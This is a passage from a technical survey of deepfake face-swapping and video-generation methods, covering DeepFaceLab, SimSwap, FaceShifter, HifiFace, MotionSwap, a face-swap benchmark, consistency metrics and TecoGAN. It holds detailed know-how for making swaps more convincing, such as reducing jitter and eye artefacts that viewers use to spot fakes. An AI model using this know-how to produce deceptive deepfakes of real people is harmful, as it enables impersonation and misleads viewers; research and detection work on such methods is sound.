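DeepFaceLab, open source since 2018, became the most popular of these programs. Petrov, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *DeepFaceLab*, describe the two-decoder design and an alternative called LIAE, which they added because two decoders carried over too little of the target video's lighting. LIAE has one encoder and one decoder for both people. Between them are two small networks: $h_1$ processes both people's faces, while $h_2$ processes only the target person's. The decoder always receives two codes side by side:

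| Task | First code | Second code |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild a source picture | $h_1$ of the source | $h_1$ of the source |
| Rebuild a target frame | $h_1$ of the target | $h_2$ of the target |
| Swap | $h_1$ of the target | $h_1$ of the target |

Wilson and colleagues interpret the decoder as taking pose, expression and lighting from the first code and identity from the second. The swap replaces the target person's identity code with a copy of the first code. Training has encoded the source person's identity in the parameters of $h_1$, so the source face appears.

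DeepFaceLab's standard loss combines structural dissimilarity and mean squared error. With the weights that Wilson and colleagues give, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = 10\,\mathcal{L}_{DSSIM} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{MSE} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{mask}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{mask}$ is the squared error in the predicted outline of the face. Petrov and colleagues chose the combination because, in their experience, the first term learned the general structure of a face faster and the second gave clearer pictures.

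They also tried an adversarial loss, which produced visibly sharper wrinkles and moles. In an enlarged two-decoder network, this loss raised the pose error from 1.06 to 1.33. The error fell to 0.99 when they added TrueFace, a training option that pulls the two people's codes closer together. These differences are small compared with the variation between videos, so the sharper skin is the more convincing result.

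The faces were still too soft. DeepFaceLab finishes with a separate network that sharpens the blended face, because Petrov and colleagues found that almost all face swappers of the time lost moles and wrinkles. Dolhansky and colleagues applied an ordinary sharpening filter to some of their swaps and found that it greatly improved the apparent quality with almost no extra computation.

### Adversarial training with few images

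A discriminator that sees only a small set of real pictures can memorise them. It then rejects everything else, however realistic, and its feedback no longer helps the generator. In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) trained an image generator on face collections of different sizes. Without a remedy for this memorisation, image quality improved at first and then declined, and the decline came earlier with fewer images.

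Karras and colleagues distort every image, real or generated, before it reaches the discriminator, including while they train the generator. The generator therefore has to match the real pictures as they appear after the same distortion. If only the real pictures were warped, the generator would learn to produce warped faces.

The generator can still learn to produce undistorted images if each distortion is sometimes skipped. If the program rotates every picture by a random multiple of 90 degrees, the discriminator cannot distinguish a collection of upright faces from a collection of upside-down ones, and the generator may learn to produce any orientation. Leaving some pictures unrotated makes upright faces the most common among the real images, so the generator has to produce upright faces to match. In the experiments, distortions were unlikely to appear in the generated images as long as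 the probability $p$ of applying each one stayed below 0.8.

**Adaptive discriminator augmentation** adjusts $p$ during training. It estimates memorisation from the discriminator's raw scores for real training images, which are positive when the discriminator considers an image real:

$$r = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{sign}(D(y))\big]$$

If 80 per cent of the scores are positive and 20 per cent negative, $r$ is 0.6, the value Karras and colleagues aim for. The program checks $r$ after every four batches of images, raising $p$ if $r$ is above this target and lowering $p$ if $r$ is below it.

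On 1,336 pictures of faces from the Metropolitan Museum of Art's collection, the method improved the FID from 57.26 to 18.22. Bias makes FID unreliable for so few images, but the kernel inception distance, a related score designed to avoid that bias, fell by an even larger proportion, from 35.66 to 2.41. Starting from a generator already trained on photographs of faces gave a kernel inception distance of 3.16 without the method and 0.81 with it.

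The right amount of distortion depends on the data. Karras and colleagues found that with 2,000 images, flips, rotations, shifts and other geometric changes gave most of the benefit, and colour changes helped a little. With 140,000 images, every type of distortion made the results worse. They tested generators of still images, so their figures do not show how much a face-swapping model would gain. Such models are likely to have a similar shortage of data, though, since thousands of frames from one video may contain only a few distinct views of a face.

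### Jitter from face alignment

None of these losses compares neighbouring frames, and the program swaps each frame separately. Dolhansky and colleagues nevertheless found that autoencoder swaps had good temporal coherence. One likely reason is that the network uses no random numbers when it makes a swap, so similar inputs usually produce similar outputs. The network also tends to blur uncertain details, and the blur changes little from frame to frame.

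Disney's team showed what happens without this smooth response by replacing each generated face with the most similar photograph from the training set. Individual frames looked good, but the video jumped as the program switched between photographs.

Much of the trembling in autoencoder swaps came from an earlier step, face alignment. A detector locates landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. The program uses them to turn, scale and shift the face into a standard position, and reverses these changes after the swap. If the detector places a landmark slightly differently in the next frame, the network receives a different crop and draws a slightly different face. Dolhansky and colleagues called this jitter "usually a telltale sign" of a deepfake, and reduced it by aligning faces consistently.

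Landmark errors are more visible at higher resolution. An error of 0.5 per cent of the image width is about 0.6 pixels at a width of 128, but 5 pixels at 1,024. Naruniec and colleagues saw facial features tremble and deform, particularly at 512 by 512 pixels and above. They attributed this partly to landmark detectors whose developers had used fairly low-resolution images and seldom tested for stability over time.

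One remedy is to smooth positions across frames. DeepFaceLab can do this with the landmarks. faceswap-GAN did it with the box around the face, first with a moving average and later with a Kalman filter. If $b_n$ is the detected position in frame $n$, the moving average is

$$\bar b_n = \alpha\, b_n + (1-\alpha)\,\bar b_{n-1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, smoothing reduces independent errors to a third of their size, but the smoothed box lags four frames behind a steadily moving head. Stronger smoothing reduces jitter further and increases the lag.

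Disney's method avoids the lag by averaging within a single frame. After a first detection, the program shifts the box around the face by 5 per cent of its width in various directions, detects the landmarks again in each of nine shifted boxes, and averages the results. The detector's errors differ from box to box, so averaging partly cancels them. In a test on 100 randomly turned, scaled and shifted still images, the landmark error stopped falling after about ten detections. Naruniec and colleagues report that nine detections removed all visible temporal artefacts at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. They judged this by watching the videos and did not measure flicker.

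The rest of their system kept the old design and used no discriminator. They trained it with an SSIM loss, starting at 4 by 4 pixels and doubling the resolution in stages. A network trained at full resolution from the start often lost the target's pose. The system still blurred extreme side views and could not convincingly swap the faces of people wearing glasses.

### Eyes in a sum over pixels

Wilson and colleagues tested whether a loss computed over the whole face neglects the eyes. According to figures they cite, the eyes cover about 5.6 per cent of the face but receive about 40 per cent of viewers' attention. If errors were spread evenly, each eye pixel would need about eleven times the weight of any other pixel for the eyes to make up 40 per cent of the loss.

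The researchers used DeepFaceLab's LIAE design to swap faces between six people in twelve pairings. They trained five versions for each pairing, or 60 models in all, at 128 by 128 pixels. One version used only the standard loss. Another switched on an existing DeepFaceLab option that adds the absolute pixel error in the eyes and mouth, with a weight of 300. A third used their new gaze loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{gaze} = \theta\,\big(3\,\mathcal{L}_{DSSIM} + 30\,\mathcal{L}_{MSE}\big)$$

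Both terms in brackets cover only the eye region. A pretrained network estimates the gaze direction in the true and reconstructed images, and $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. The loss therefore penalizes errors in the eyes more when the person appears to be looking the wrong way. The remaining versions combined the two additions or introduced the gaze loss only in the final phase of training.

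The average gaze error in the finished swaps was 5.98 degrees with the standard loss, 4.85 with the eye-and-mouth option and 4.71 with the gaze loss. Both improvements over the standard loss were statistically significant, but the difference between them was not. The gaze loss was trained with the same network that measured the error, which could have favoured it. However, the eye-and-mouth option did almost as well without using that network in training. Giving the neglected pixels more weight therefore seems to account for most of the gain.

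Wilson and colleagues also showed swaps and real videos to 109 people, who noticed much less difference between the losses. Participants judged 71 per cent of the swaps to be fake with the standard loss, 67 per cent with the eye-and-mouth option and 71 per cent with the gaze loss, but these differences were not significant. Among the swaps they recognised as fake, they named the eyes as a clue in 71 per cent with the standard loss and 63 per cent with the gaze loss. The paper's abstract presents this as a reduction, but it was not significant either ($p = 0.13$).

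Wilson and colleagues suggest that concentrating on the eyes alone can make the mouth less accurate. Participants named the mouth as a clue in 53 per cent of recognised fakes with the standard loss and 66 per cent with the gaze loss, but 44 per cent with the option that also protected the mouth.

### Swapping without a decoder for each person

By 2022, researchers had a second family of face swappers. *DFGC 2022* (2022), an account of a competition in making and detecting deepfakes, describes systems such as FaceShifter, which take the source identity as an input and so need no new decoder for each person. SimSwap is a more efficient successor that can swap any face from one photograph. In 2024, Wilson and colleagues still called DeepFaceLab, one of the older programs, the most popular system for face swaps in visual effects. The newer systems still had no ground-truth images of swaps to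 learn from, which LivingSwap later addressed by training on reversed face swaps.

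## SimSwap: swapping any face from one photograph

SimSwap, a face-swapping system that needs only one photograph of the source, was presented at a conference in 2020. *SimSwap* (2021) explains that earlier systems either could not handle new people or lost details of the target such as expression and gaze direction. SimSwap makes the source identity an input to the generator so that it can handle new people, and adds a loss called weak feature matching to preserve the target's details.

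### How the identity enters the generator

SimSwap uses an identity code instead of the separate decoder that the 2017 design needed for each person. ArcFace, a pretrained face-recognition network, produces this code by turning the source photograph into 512 numbers. An encoder turns the target image into feature maps, which are grids of numbers that each record where a certain pattern occurs in the image. Nine processing steps called ID-Blocks combine the identity code with the feature maps, and a decoder turns the result into the swapped image.

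Each block relies on adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN), a technique from style transfer. It changes a feature map $h$ according to the identity code $v$:

$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(h,v) = \sigma_v\,\frac{h-\mu(h)}{\sigma(h)} + \mu_v$$

Here $\mu(h)$ and $\sigma(h)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the map over all positions, and a trained layer computes their replacements, $\mu_v$ and $\sigma_v$, from the code. Suppose a map has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, and its value at the corner of the mouth is 8. If the replacements are a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, the new value is 7, which is still two standard deviations above the mean.

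AdaIN scales and shifts every position in a feature map by the same amounts, so the identity code can strengthen or weaken a pattern but cannot move it. The layout comes from the target image, which helps the swapped face keep the target's pose and expression. The convolutional layers between AdaIN steps mix neighbouring positions and different maps, so a series of blocks can still reshape a nose or an eyebrow.

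### The full loss

SimSwap's training minimises a sum of five terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = 10\,\mathcal{L}_{id} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{rec} + \mathcal{L}_{adv} + 10^{-5}\,\mathcal{L}_{GP} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{wFM}$$

Jiang and Dong (2022), in *Facke*, rebuilt the system and give the identity loss a weight of 30 instead of 10.

The reconstruction loss uses absolute differences and, as in FaceShifter, applies only to same-person pairs. Training alternates between batches of these pairs and batches that pair different people. According to Jiang and Dong, SimSwap's same-person pairs use the same picture twice. They tried two different pictures of each person, hoping the network would learn to separate identity from lighting and pose. The distance between the identity codes of the output and the source rose from 0.012 to 0.016, so the change did not help.

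The adversarial loss is the hinge version, in which the discriminator gives a raw score instead of a probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_D = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,1-D(y))\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,1+D(\hat y))\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{adv} = -\mathbb{E}\big[D(\hat y)\big]$$

The discriminator's loss is zero for a real image with a score of 1 or higher and for a generated image with a score of −1 or lower. The generator lowers its loss by raising the scores of its images. SimSwap has two discriminators at different scales, which Jiang and Dong say improves results when the head is turned far to one side.

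The gradient penalty $\mathcal{L}_{GP}$ keeps the discriminator from reacting too sharply to small changes in an image, since such reactions would give the generator erratic feedback:

$$\mathcal{L}_{GP} = \big(\lVert \nabla D(\hat x)\rVert_2 - 1\big)^2$$

$\hat x$ is a random blend of a real and a generated image. Because the penalty's weight is tiny, even a gradient of length 101 adds only 0.1 to the total loss, so the penalty restrains only extremely large gradients.

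Jiang and Dong also trained a variational autoencoder with an identity loss but no adversarial loss. Its faces had vague edges, looked pasted on and did not match the pose of the target's head. Its identity loss was 0.005, lower than SimSwap's 0.008. But a second recognition network, not used in training, measured a distance of 0.020 between its faces and the source, compared with 0.012 for SimSwap. Without a discriminator, the autoencoder had partly learned to fit the particular recognition network used to compute its loss.

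### Weak feature matching

Feature matching comes from pix2pixHD, an image-translation system that had a true image for every output. It passes the output and the true image through the discriminator and compares the results layer by layer. Face swapping has no true image, so SimSwap compares the output with the target image, and only in the discriminator's later layers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{wFM} = \sum_{i=m}^{M} \frac{1}{N_i}\,\big\lVert D^{(i)}(\hat y) - D^{(i)}(y_t) \big\rVert_1$$

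$D^{(i)}$ is the output of the discriminator's $i$-th layer, $N_i$ is the number of values in it, $m$ is the first layer included and $M$ is the last.

Early layers respond to small patches of the image, such as skin texture, the edge of an eyebrow or a mole. Matching them would penalise the output wherever its fine detail differs from the target's, but many of those differences make it another person's face. The identity loss and the matching loss would then favour conflicting changes to the same pixels. Deeper layers combine information from larger areas and depend less on exact texture, so the output can match them with different skin and eyebrows if the head is turned the same way and the mouth is equally open. Johnson and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in a classification network.

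Weak feature matching needs no pose or expression labels for the training images, but it preserves pose and expression only as far as the discriminator's deep features register them. Those features may also register the outline of the target's face, which should change in a swap. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *HifiFace*, argue that the loss makes SimSwap's faces less similar to the source, especially in shape. *StyleSwap* (2022) nevertheless kept it to preserve expression.

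### FaceShifter and HifiFace

FaceShifter, which came out shortly before SimSwap, learns where in the image to apply the source identity. At each level of detail, its generator computes one version of the feature maps from the identity code, $I$, and another from the target's attributes, $A$. A learned mask $M$, with values between 0 and 1, blends them:

$$h = (1-M)\,A + M\,I$$

Li, Bao and colleagues looked at these masks and found that the identity version had the most influence at the first levels. At the middle levels, it was active mainly around the eyes, mouth and contours of the face.

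A second network restores objects in front of the face, such as glasses or a hand. The program finds these objects by giving the first network the same picture as both source and target. The picture should come back unchanged, but the network tends to erase anything that covers the face. The difference between the picture and the output therefore shows where the object was, and the second network uses this difference to put the object back, so nobody has to outline the objects by hand.

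HifiFace concentrates on face shape. Wang and colleagues argue that recognition networks respond more to texture than to geometry, so the identity code contains too little information about, for example, the width of a jaw. They add a 3D face model, which describes a shape $S$ as an average face plus adjustments for identity and expression:

$$S = \bar S + B_{id}\,\alpha + B_{exp}\,\beta$$

$B_{id}$ and $B_{exp}$ contain typical ways faces vary, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ specify how much of each to add. HifiFace takes $\alpha$ from the source face and $\beta$ from the target, and passes both to the generator along with the identity code. An additional loss penalises the distance between the landmarks of this combined face and those of the output.

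Wang and colleagues compared the three systems on videos from FaceForensics++, a dataset for testing deepfake detectors. Identity retrieval is the share of swapped faces whose nearest match among the original faces is the correct source.

| System | Identity retrieval | Pose error | Shape error | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceShifter | 97.38% | 2.96 | 0.511 | 22.34 |
| SimSwap | 92.83% | 1.53 | 0.540 | 31.17 |
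| HifiFace | 98.48% | 2.63 | 0.437 | 25.29 |

SimSwap was the fastest and followed the target's head pose most closely, but its swaps matched the source least often. The weak feature matching loss could explain this if it preserves the target's attributes but weakens the transfer of identity. The systems differ in many other ways, however, so the table doesn't show that this loss alone caused the gap.

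### MotionSwap and changing weights

SimSwap's weights stay the same throughout training. Patil, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *MotionSwap*, modified the system and let two of the weights shrink as training progressed:

$$\lambda(t) = \lambda^{\max}\left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Here $t$ is the current step and $T$ is the total, 400,000. The identity weight starts at 40 and the reconstruction weight at 2, while the feature-matching weight stays at 10. With $\gamma=1$, the identity and reconstruction weights halve by the midpoint and reach zero at the end. Patil and colleagues wanted to train the network on identity first and then mainly on attributes and realism.

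They report the following results:

| Weights | Identity similarity | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.79 | 38.2 |
| Shrinking, $\gamma=0.5$ | 0.82 | 35.1 |
| Shrinking, $\gamma=1$ | 0.85 | 32.8 |
| Shrinking, $\gamma=2$ | 0.83 | 33.9 |

Surprisingly, identity similarity improved as the identity loss faded out. This may be because the training steps also shrank over time, leaving the late steps too small to undo what the network had learned. The comparison did not score pose or expression, so it does not show whether these attributes benefited as intended. MotionSwap also added two kinds of attention layer, which let distant parts of the image influence one another. With both, identity similarity rose from 0.76 to 0.85.

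Patil and colleagues also cite the fall in identity loss during training, from 40.273 to 0.076, as evidence that identity was better preserved. Those values appear to include the shrinking weight, because the cosine-based loss itself cannot exceed 2. Dividing by the weight gives a loss of about 1.01 at step 1,000, 0.21 at step 100,000 and 0.14 at step 300,000. Between steps 100,000 and 300,000, the logged value fell by 77 per cent, but the unweighted loss fell by only 31 per cent. A loss of 0.14 corresponds to a similarity of 0.86, close to the reported 0.85.

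MotionSwap processes each frame of a video independently. Patil and colleagues list the resulting inconsistencies between frames among its limitations.

### The CASIA FaceSwapping benchmark

Developers often test their face swappers on FaceForensics++, but some people appear in more than one of its videos, which makes identity retrieval unreliable. Li, Wang and colleagues found Vladimir Putin in two videos and Barack Obama in three. For their benchmark, published in May 2026, they filmed 1,291 people in 4K with mobile phones. Each person recorded one ordinary video and one with changes in head pose, expression or lighting.

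The benchmark has three protocols. The normal protocol consists of 4,500 pairs of ordinary videos, with both people in a pair from the same ethnic group. The cross-ethnicity protocol has 1,200 pairs from different groups, and the cross-attribute protocol has 4,300 pairs that combine an ordinary video with a varied one. Li, Wang and colleagues ran 14 publicly available systems without retraining them. Six of the results under the normal protocol were:

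| System | Identity retrieval | Pose error | Expression error | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsightFace | 96.92% | 2.84 | 2.64 | 30.50 |
| Face-Adapter | 95.49% | 4.38 | 2.95 | 23.83 |
| HifiFace | 93.37% | 3.59 | 3.12 | 20.40 |
| SimSwap | 90.00% | 2.14 | 2.43 | 21.75 |
| FaceShifter | 66.41% | 5.26 | 3.64 | 169.11 |
| FSGAN | 65.08% | 3.34 | 2.35 | 56.23 |

The conflict between identity and attributes is clearest between InsightFace and SimSwap. SimSwap's pose error is a quarter lower than InsightFace's, but its identity retrieval is seven percentage points worse. The other 12 systems did worse than InsightFace on both measures, so they could in principle improve one without worsening the other. FSGAN had the lowest expression error, but about a third of its swaps failed to match the right person.

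Identity retrieval fell for all 14 systems in the cross-attribute protocol. InsightFace dropped by 1.8 points, SimSwap by 8.5, and RGISwap by almost 18, from 80.84 per cent under normal conditions. A system that looks adequate on calm, evenly lit faces can fail much more often when the source and target differ in pose, expression or lighting.

FaceShifter's 66.41 per cent is far below the 97.38 per cent in its designers' test. The two tests used different videos, and the publicly available model may not be the one the designers measured. Its FID of 169.11, the worst in the benchmark, also suggests that something went wrong with this model or its setup. The result is weak evidence about FaceShifter's design, but it is useful for testing the benchmark's steadiness scores.

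### What the steadiness scores measure

Li, Wang and colleagues warn that applying image-based models to video often causes flicker and identity drift. To measure steadiness, they took 100 frames from each of 30 videos, a little over three seconds per video at 30 frames per second. They scored both the full 4K frames and 256-by-256-pixel crops of the face.

The two scores come from *VBench* (2023), a benchmark for video generators. A pretrained network converts each frame into a list of features $d_t$, and the program compares every frame with the first frame and with the one before it. In the form that *VideoMark* (2025) gives, the score for a clip of $T$ frames is

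$$C = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\frac{\cos(d_1,d_t)+\cos(d_{t-1},d_t)}{2}$$

Subject consistency uses features from DINO, a network trained on unlabeled images. Background consistency uses features from CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. According to *ConsistI2V* (2024), CLIP was chosen because its features capture the general content of a scene and are not sensitive to changes in the subject. That makes sense for a landscape with a person in it, but a close crop of a face contains hardly any background, so the background score largely measures the face, using features that are not sensitive to changes in it.

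Twelve of the 14 systems had subject consistency between 97.1 and 98.3 per cent on the face crops under the normal protocol, and all 14 scored between 98.7 and 99.4 per cent on the full frames. The scores are high partly because most of the content stays the same. Every crop shows a face in roughly the same position, and most of a full frame is original footage. A trembling tooth or eyelid has little effect on features that summarise the whole picture.

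Cosine similarity also compresses small changes. Suppose each frame's features consist of a constant part of length 1 and a random part of length $\varepsilon$, which points in a new direction in every frame, at right angles to all the others. The similarity between any two frames is then

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon^2}$$

Halving the flicker from $\varepsilon = 0.1$ to $\varepsilon = 0.05$ raises the score only from 99.0 per cent to about 99.8 per cent, even though a viewer might easily see the difference.

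Such small gaps are also hard to distinguish from chance. *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control* (2026) reports an average subject consistency of 97.7 per cent for a set of clips from the video generator Wan, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points between clips. If the face videos varied as much, an average over 30 of them would have a standard error of about 0.35 points, and ten of the 14 swappers are within 0.46 points of one another. Testing every system on the same videos makes the comparison more precise than this estimate implies, but Li, Wang and colleagues give no margins of error.

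FaceShifter had the worst images but the highest overall score for steadiness on the face crops, 97.65 per cent averaged over both measures and all three protocols. The formula compares a video only with itself, so distorting a face the same way in every frame does not lower the score. Any movement reduces the score, even when it is correct. FaceShifter also had the largest expression error, which might mean that its faces moved less than they should have and so scored higher. The published figures cannot confirm this, because an expression error can also come from moving in the wrong way.

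*WorldArena* (2026), a benchmark for models that simulate environments for robots, guards against a related problem. Video generators can earn artificially high consistency scores by producing almost static clips, so WorldArena reduces the score if the amount of motion, $S_{dyn}$, is below a threshold $\gamma$:

$$S = C\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{S_{dyn}}{\gamma}\right)$$

A clip with half the required motion keeps half its score. A fixed threshold would suit face swapping less well because the right amount of motion depends on the target video. A person who sits still in the target video should stay still after the swap.

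The scores do pick up severe instability. FSLSD and DiffSwap, which had the lowest identity retrieval, also had the lowest subject consistency on face crops, at 94.88 and 95.58 per cent under the normal protocol. DiffSwap is a diffusion system, and new random noise in each frame could cause flicker, though the benchmark did not test this.

VBench's subject consistency score can miss smaller faults. *Towards Subject Consistency over Dynamic Subject Sets in Video Generation* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which researchers inserted inconsistencies into videos of simple shapes, such as circles and triangles, and the score hardly changed. Their alternative tracks each object and compares its features separately. A similar approach for faces could score the eyes, teeth and skin individually, so that steady hair and clothing would not hide a flickering mouth.

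The benchmark also lacks scores for the untouched target videos. These would show how much the features change when a real person talks and moves, and a good swap should come close to that value. Without them, FaceShifter's 97.65 per cent could mean either that it preserved the natural motion or that it removed some.

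## TecoGAN: judging several frames at once

SimSwap and similar models learn from still images, so their training loss does not rise when a tooth or an eyelid jitters between frames. A discriminator that also judges several frames together can learn to reject frames that look natural one by one but not in sequence, so the generator has to make the sequence look natural too. Two systems from 2018, vid2vid and TecoGAN, use such a discriminator.

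### vid2vid

vid2vid turns a sequence of simple drawings into realistic video. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Video-to-Video Synthesis*, tested it mainly on street scenes, where the drawing labels each pixel as road, car, tree and so on. For faces they used 854 videos of news briefings from FaceForensics. A program joined the landmarks in each frame into a line sketch, and the network learned to turn the sketches back into video. A sketch records pose and expression but not skin or eye colour, and Wang and colleagues suggest using the model to change the face in existing footage.

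The generator produces the frames in order. For each one it receives the current drawing, the two previous drawings and its own two previous output frames. With only one previous frame, training became unstable, and using more than two improved the quality very little. The new frame is a blend:

$$\hat y_n = (1-m_n)\,\tilde y_{n-1} + m_n\,h_n$$

As before, $\tilde y_{n-1}$ is the previous output frame warped along the optical flow, which the network estimates. $h_n$ is a newly generated image, and the learned mask $m_n$ lies between 0 and 1 at each pixel. A cheek that has only moved can come almost entirely from the old frame, but teeth that appear when the lips part must come from the new image. When the camera moves closer, repeatedly enlarging the old frame would blur it, so the network uses intermediate mask values to blend in new detail gradually.

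An image discriminator judges single frames together with their drawings. A video discriminator judges several consecutive frames together with the optical flow of the real video, and repeats this at lower frame rates to catch slower changes. Apart from some feature-matching terms, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{image} + \mathcal{L}_{video} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{flow}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{flow} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{n=2}^{T}\Big(\lVert f_n - f_n^{*}\rVert_1 + \lVert W(y_{n-1},f_n) - y_n\rVert_1\Big)$$

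Here $f_n$ is the network's flow estimate, $f_n^{*}$ is the flow that a separate program measured in the real video, and $W(y,f)$ is frame $y$ warped along flow $f$. The second term is a warping loss that compares real frames only with other real frames, so it trains the flow estimate and cannot reward a blurred output.

Wang and colleagues showed people pairs of street videos and asked which looked more like real footage. People chose the full system in 84 per cent of comparisons with a version that had no video discriminator, and in 67 per cent of comparisons with a version that drew every frame from scratch. They chose it over pix2pixHD, which translates each frame separately, in 87 per cent of comparisons, but in only 61 per cent on a second set of street scenes.

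In another comparison, viewers preferred a more detailed video to a steadier one 80 per cent of the time. The detailed version used a separate network to draw foreground objects such as cars, which made the images much better but added slight flicker. For faces, Wang and colleagues show example clips but give no scores.

vid2vid could still lose track of an object's appearance over time, and a car sometimes changed colour gradually. *Translation-based Video-to-Video Synthesis* (2024), a survey, attributes this weakness to generating frames in sequence, which keeps neighbouring frames consistent but not distant ones.

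### Three frames, plain and aligned

Chu, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Temporal Coherence via Self-Supervision for GAN-based Video Generation*, used a single discriminator for both detail and motion. They tested their system, TecoGAN, on two tasks. In super-resolution, TecoGAN enlarges a video fourfold and has the true large frames to train on. In unpaired translation, it turns footage of one person into footage of another, such as Donald Trump into Barack Obama, and learns from two unmatched sets of frames. This is close to reenactment, because Obama's face should appear with Trump's expressions.

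The generator receives the current input frame $u_n$ and its own previous output, warped into place, so $\hat y_n = G(u_n, \tilde y_{n-1})$. The discriminator receives three successive frames in two forms:

$$(\hat y_{n-1},\ \hat y_n,\ \hat y_{n+1}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (\tilde y_{n-1},\ \hat y_n,\ \tilde y_{n+1})$$

In the second form, the program warps both neighbours to line up with the middle frame. When a head moves by three pixels, nearly every textured pixel changes in the plain frames, so flicker is hard to separate from motion. After alignment, flicker accounts for much more of the remaining change. The plain frames are still useful where the flow estimate is wrong. Estimates are worst at the edges of the picture, where objects enter and leave, so Chu and colleagues blank out a 16-pixel border in the aligned frames.

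The TecoGAN paper compares different discriminator inputs on simulated smoke. With plain frames alone, the smoke lacked sharp structure and moved smoothly but dully. Adding the estimated flow, as vid2vid does, hardly helped. Adding the aligned frames gave more detail and livelier motion. The best version began training with the same frame repeated three times, so that the discriminator first learned about still images, and introduced aligned and plain frames later.

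For super-resolution, the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{rec} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{VGG} + \mathcal{L}_{D} + 0.001\,\mathcal{L}_{adv} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{PP} + \mathcal{L}_{flow}$$

Both $\mathcal{L}_{VGG}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{D}$ are perceptual losses of the form $1-\cos(\phi(\hat y),\phi(y))$. In the first, the features $\phi$ come from VGG-19, an image-classification network. In the second, they come from the discriminator, which takes three frames as input, so its features also describe change over time. $\mathcal{L}_{flow}$ is a warping loss on the input frames and again trains only the flow estimate.

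### Drift and the ping-pong loss

Feeding each output back into the generator helps detail persist, but it also lets errors grow. Suppose the generator strengthens a wrinkle's contrast by 5 per cent in every frame. Across the discriminator's three frames, the contrast grows by only 10 per cent, which may pass as natural. By frame 10, where the training clips end, it is 1.55 times the original, and by frame 40 it would be 6.7 times.

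The **ping-pong loss** detects this by running the sequence forwards and then backwards. From ten input frames, the program builds a sequence of 19, $u_1,\dots,u_9,u_{10},u_9,\dots,u_1$. Each input except the last now has two outputs, $\hat y_n$ on the way out and $\hat y'_n$ on the way back, and the loss penalises the difference ($N$ is 10 here):

$$\mathcal{L}_{PP} = \sum_{n=1}^{N-1}\lVert \hat y_n - \hat y'_n\rVert_2$$

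In the example, the wrinkle's contrast is 1 in the first frame and 2.41 when the sequence returns to that frame. The loss measures this difference of 1.41, whereas the first two frames differ by only 0.05.

The Ping-Pong loss does not penalize flicker. A generator that ignored its previous output would produce the same image for the same input in both directions, so the loss would be zero even if details jumped from one frame to the next. A frozen video would also have zero loss. TecoGAN relies on the discriminator to prevent both.

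A distance between pixels usually favours blur, but Chu and colleagues argue that this one does not, because it compares two of the generator's own outputs rather than comparing an output with one of many possible true images. Their argument probably does not hold for details that a later frame reveals. If a mouth opens in frame 5, the generator can use the real teeth on the way back to frame 1, where it first had to guess. The loss penalises that correction, so it might encourage a blurry first guess or train the generator to discard the revealed detail.

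Running the sequence back also gives the network longer clips to learn from. To separate this effect from that of the penalty, Chu and colleagues trained a version on the 19-frame sequences without the penalty. On a clip of foliage, a network trained on ten frames showed strong streaks by frame 15. The longer sequences alone delayed them until frame 32. With the penalty, no streaks appeared in 40 frames, or in other clips of up to 233 frames. *Learning Long-Term Style-Preserving Blind Video Temporal Consistency* (2021) later combined the ping-pong scheme with masked warping losses.

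### Two scores for change over time

Chu and colleagues introduced two scores that compare the change between output frames with the change between real frames:

$$\mathrm{tOF} = \lVert OF(y_{n-1},y_n) - OF(\hat y_{n-1},\hat y_n)\rVert_1$$

$$\mathrm{tLP} = \lvert LP(y_{n-1},y_n) - LP(\hat y_{n-1},\hat y_n)\rvert$$

$OF$ is the optical flow between two frames, and $LP$ is their LPIPS distance, a perceptual distance calibrated to human judgements. If two real frames differ by 0.05 in LPIPS, a frozen output, whose frames differ by 0, has a tLP error of 0.05, and a flickering output whose frames differ by, say, 0.12 has an error of 0.07. Because tLP compares only amounts of change, an output with a frozen face and flickering hair could match the real amount by accident, which is a reason to report tOF as well.

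The results below are averages over four standard test clips. LPIPS, in the first column, compares each output frame with the true one. Lower is better in the first three columns. DUF is a super-resolution network trained without a discriminator, and bicubic enlargement interpolates between pixels.

| System | LPIPS (×10) | tLP (×100) | tOF (×10) | Warping error (×100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image discriminator only | 1.727 | 2.160 | 2.157 | 6.852 |
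| Image and temporal discriminators | 1.770 | 0.614 | 2.198 | 5.071 |
| The same, with ping-pong loss | 1.733 | 0.489 | 2.103 | 4.369 |
| One three-frame discriminator, with ping-pong loss | 1.743 | 0.718 | 2.082 | 4.076 |
| Full TecoGAN (larger generator) | 1.623 | 0.668 | 1.897 | 4.961 |
| DUF | 2.607 | 1.329 | 1.588 | 3.298 |
| Bicubic enlargement | 5.036 | 2.144 | 5.578 | 3.152 |
| Real video | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.184 |

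Adding a temporal discriminator reduced the tLP error by more than two thirds and left the detail score almost unchanged. The ping-pong loss looks less important here than in the foliage clip. Merging the two discriminators made tLP slightly worse, so the case for merging them is mainly practical. Separate discriminators needed about 70 per cent more memory, and Chu and colleagues had to adjust the weights by hand over many training runs to keep the two in balance.

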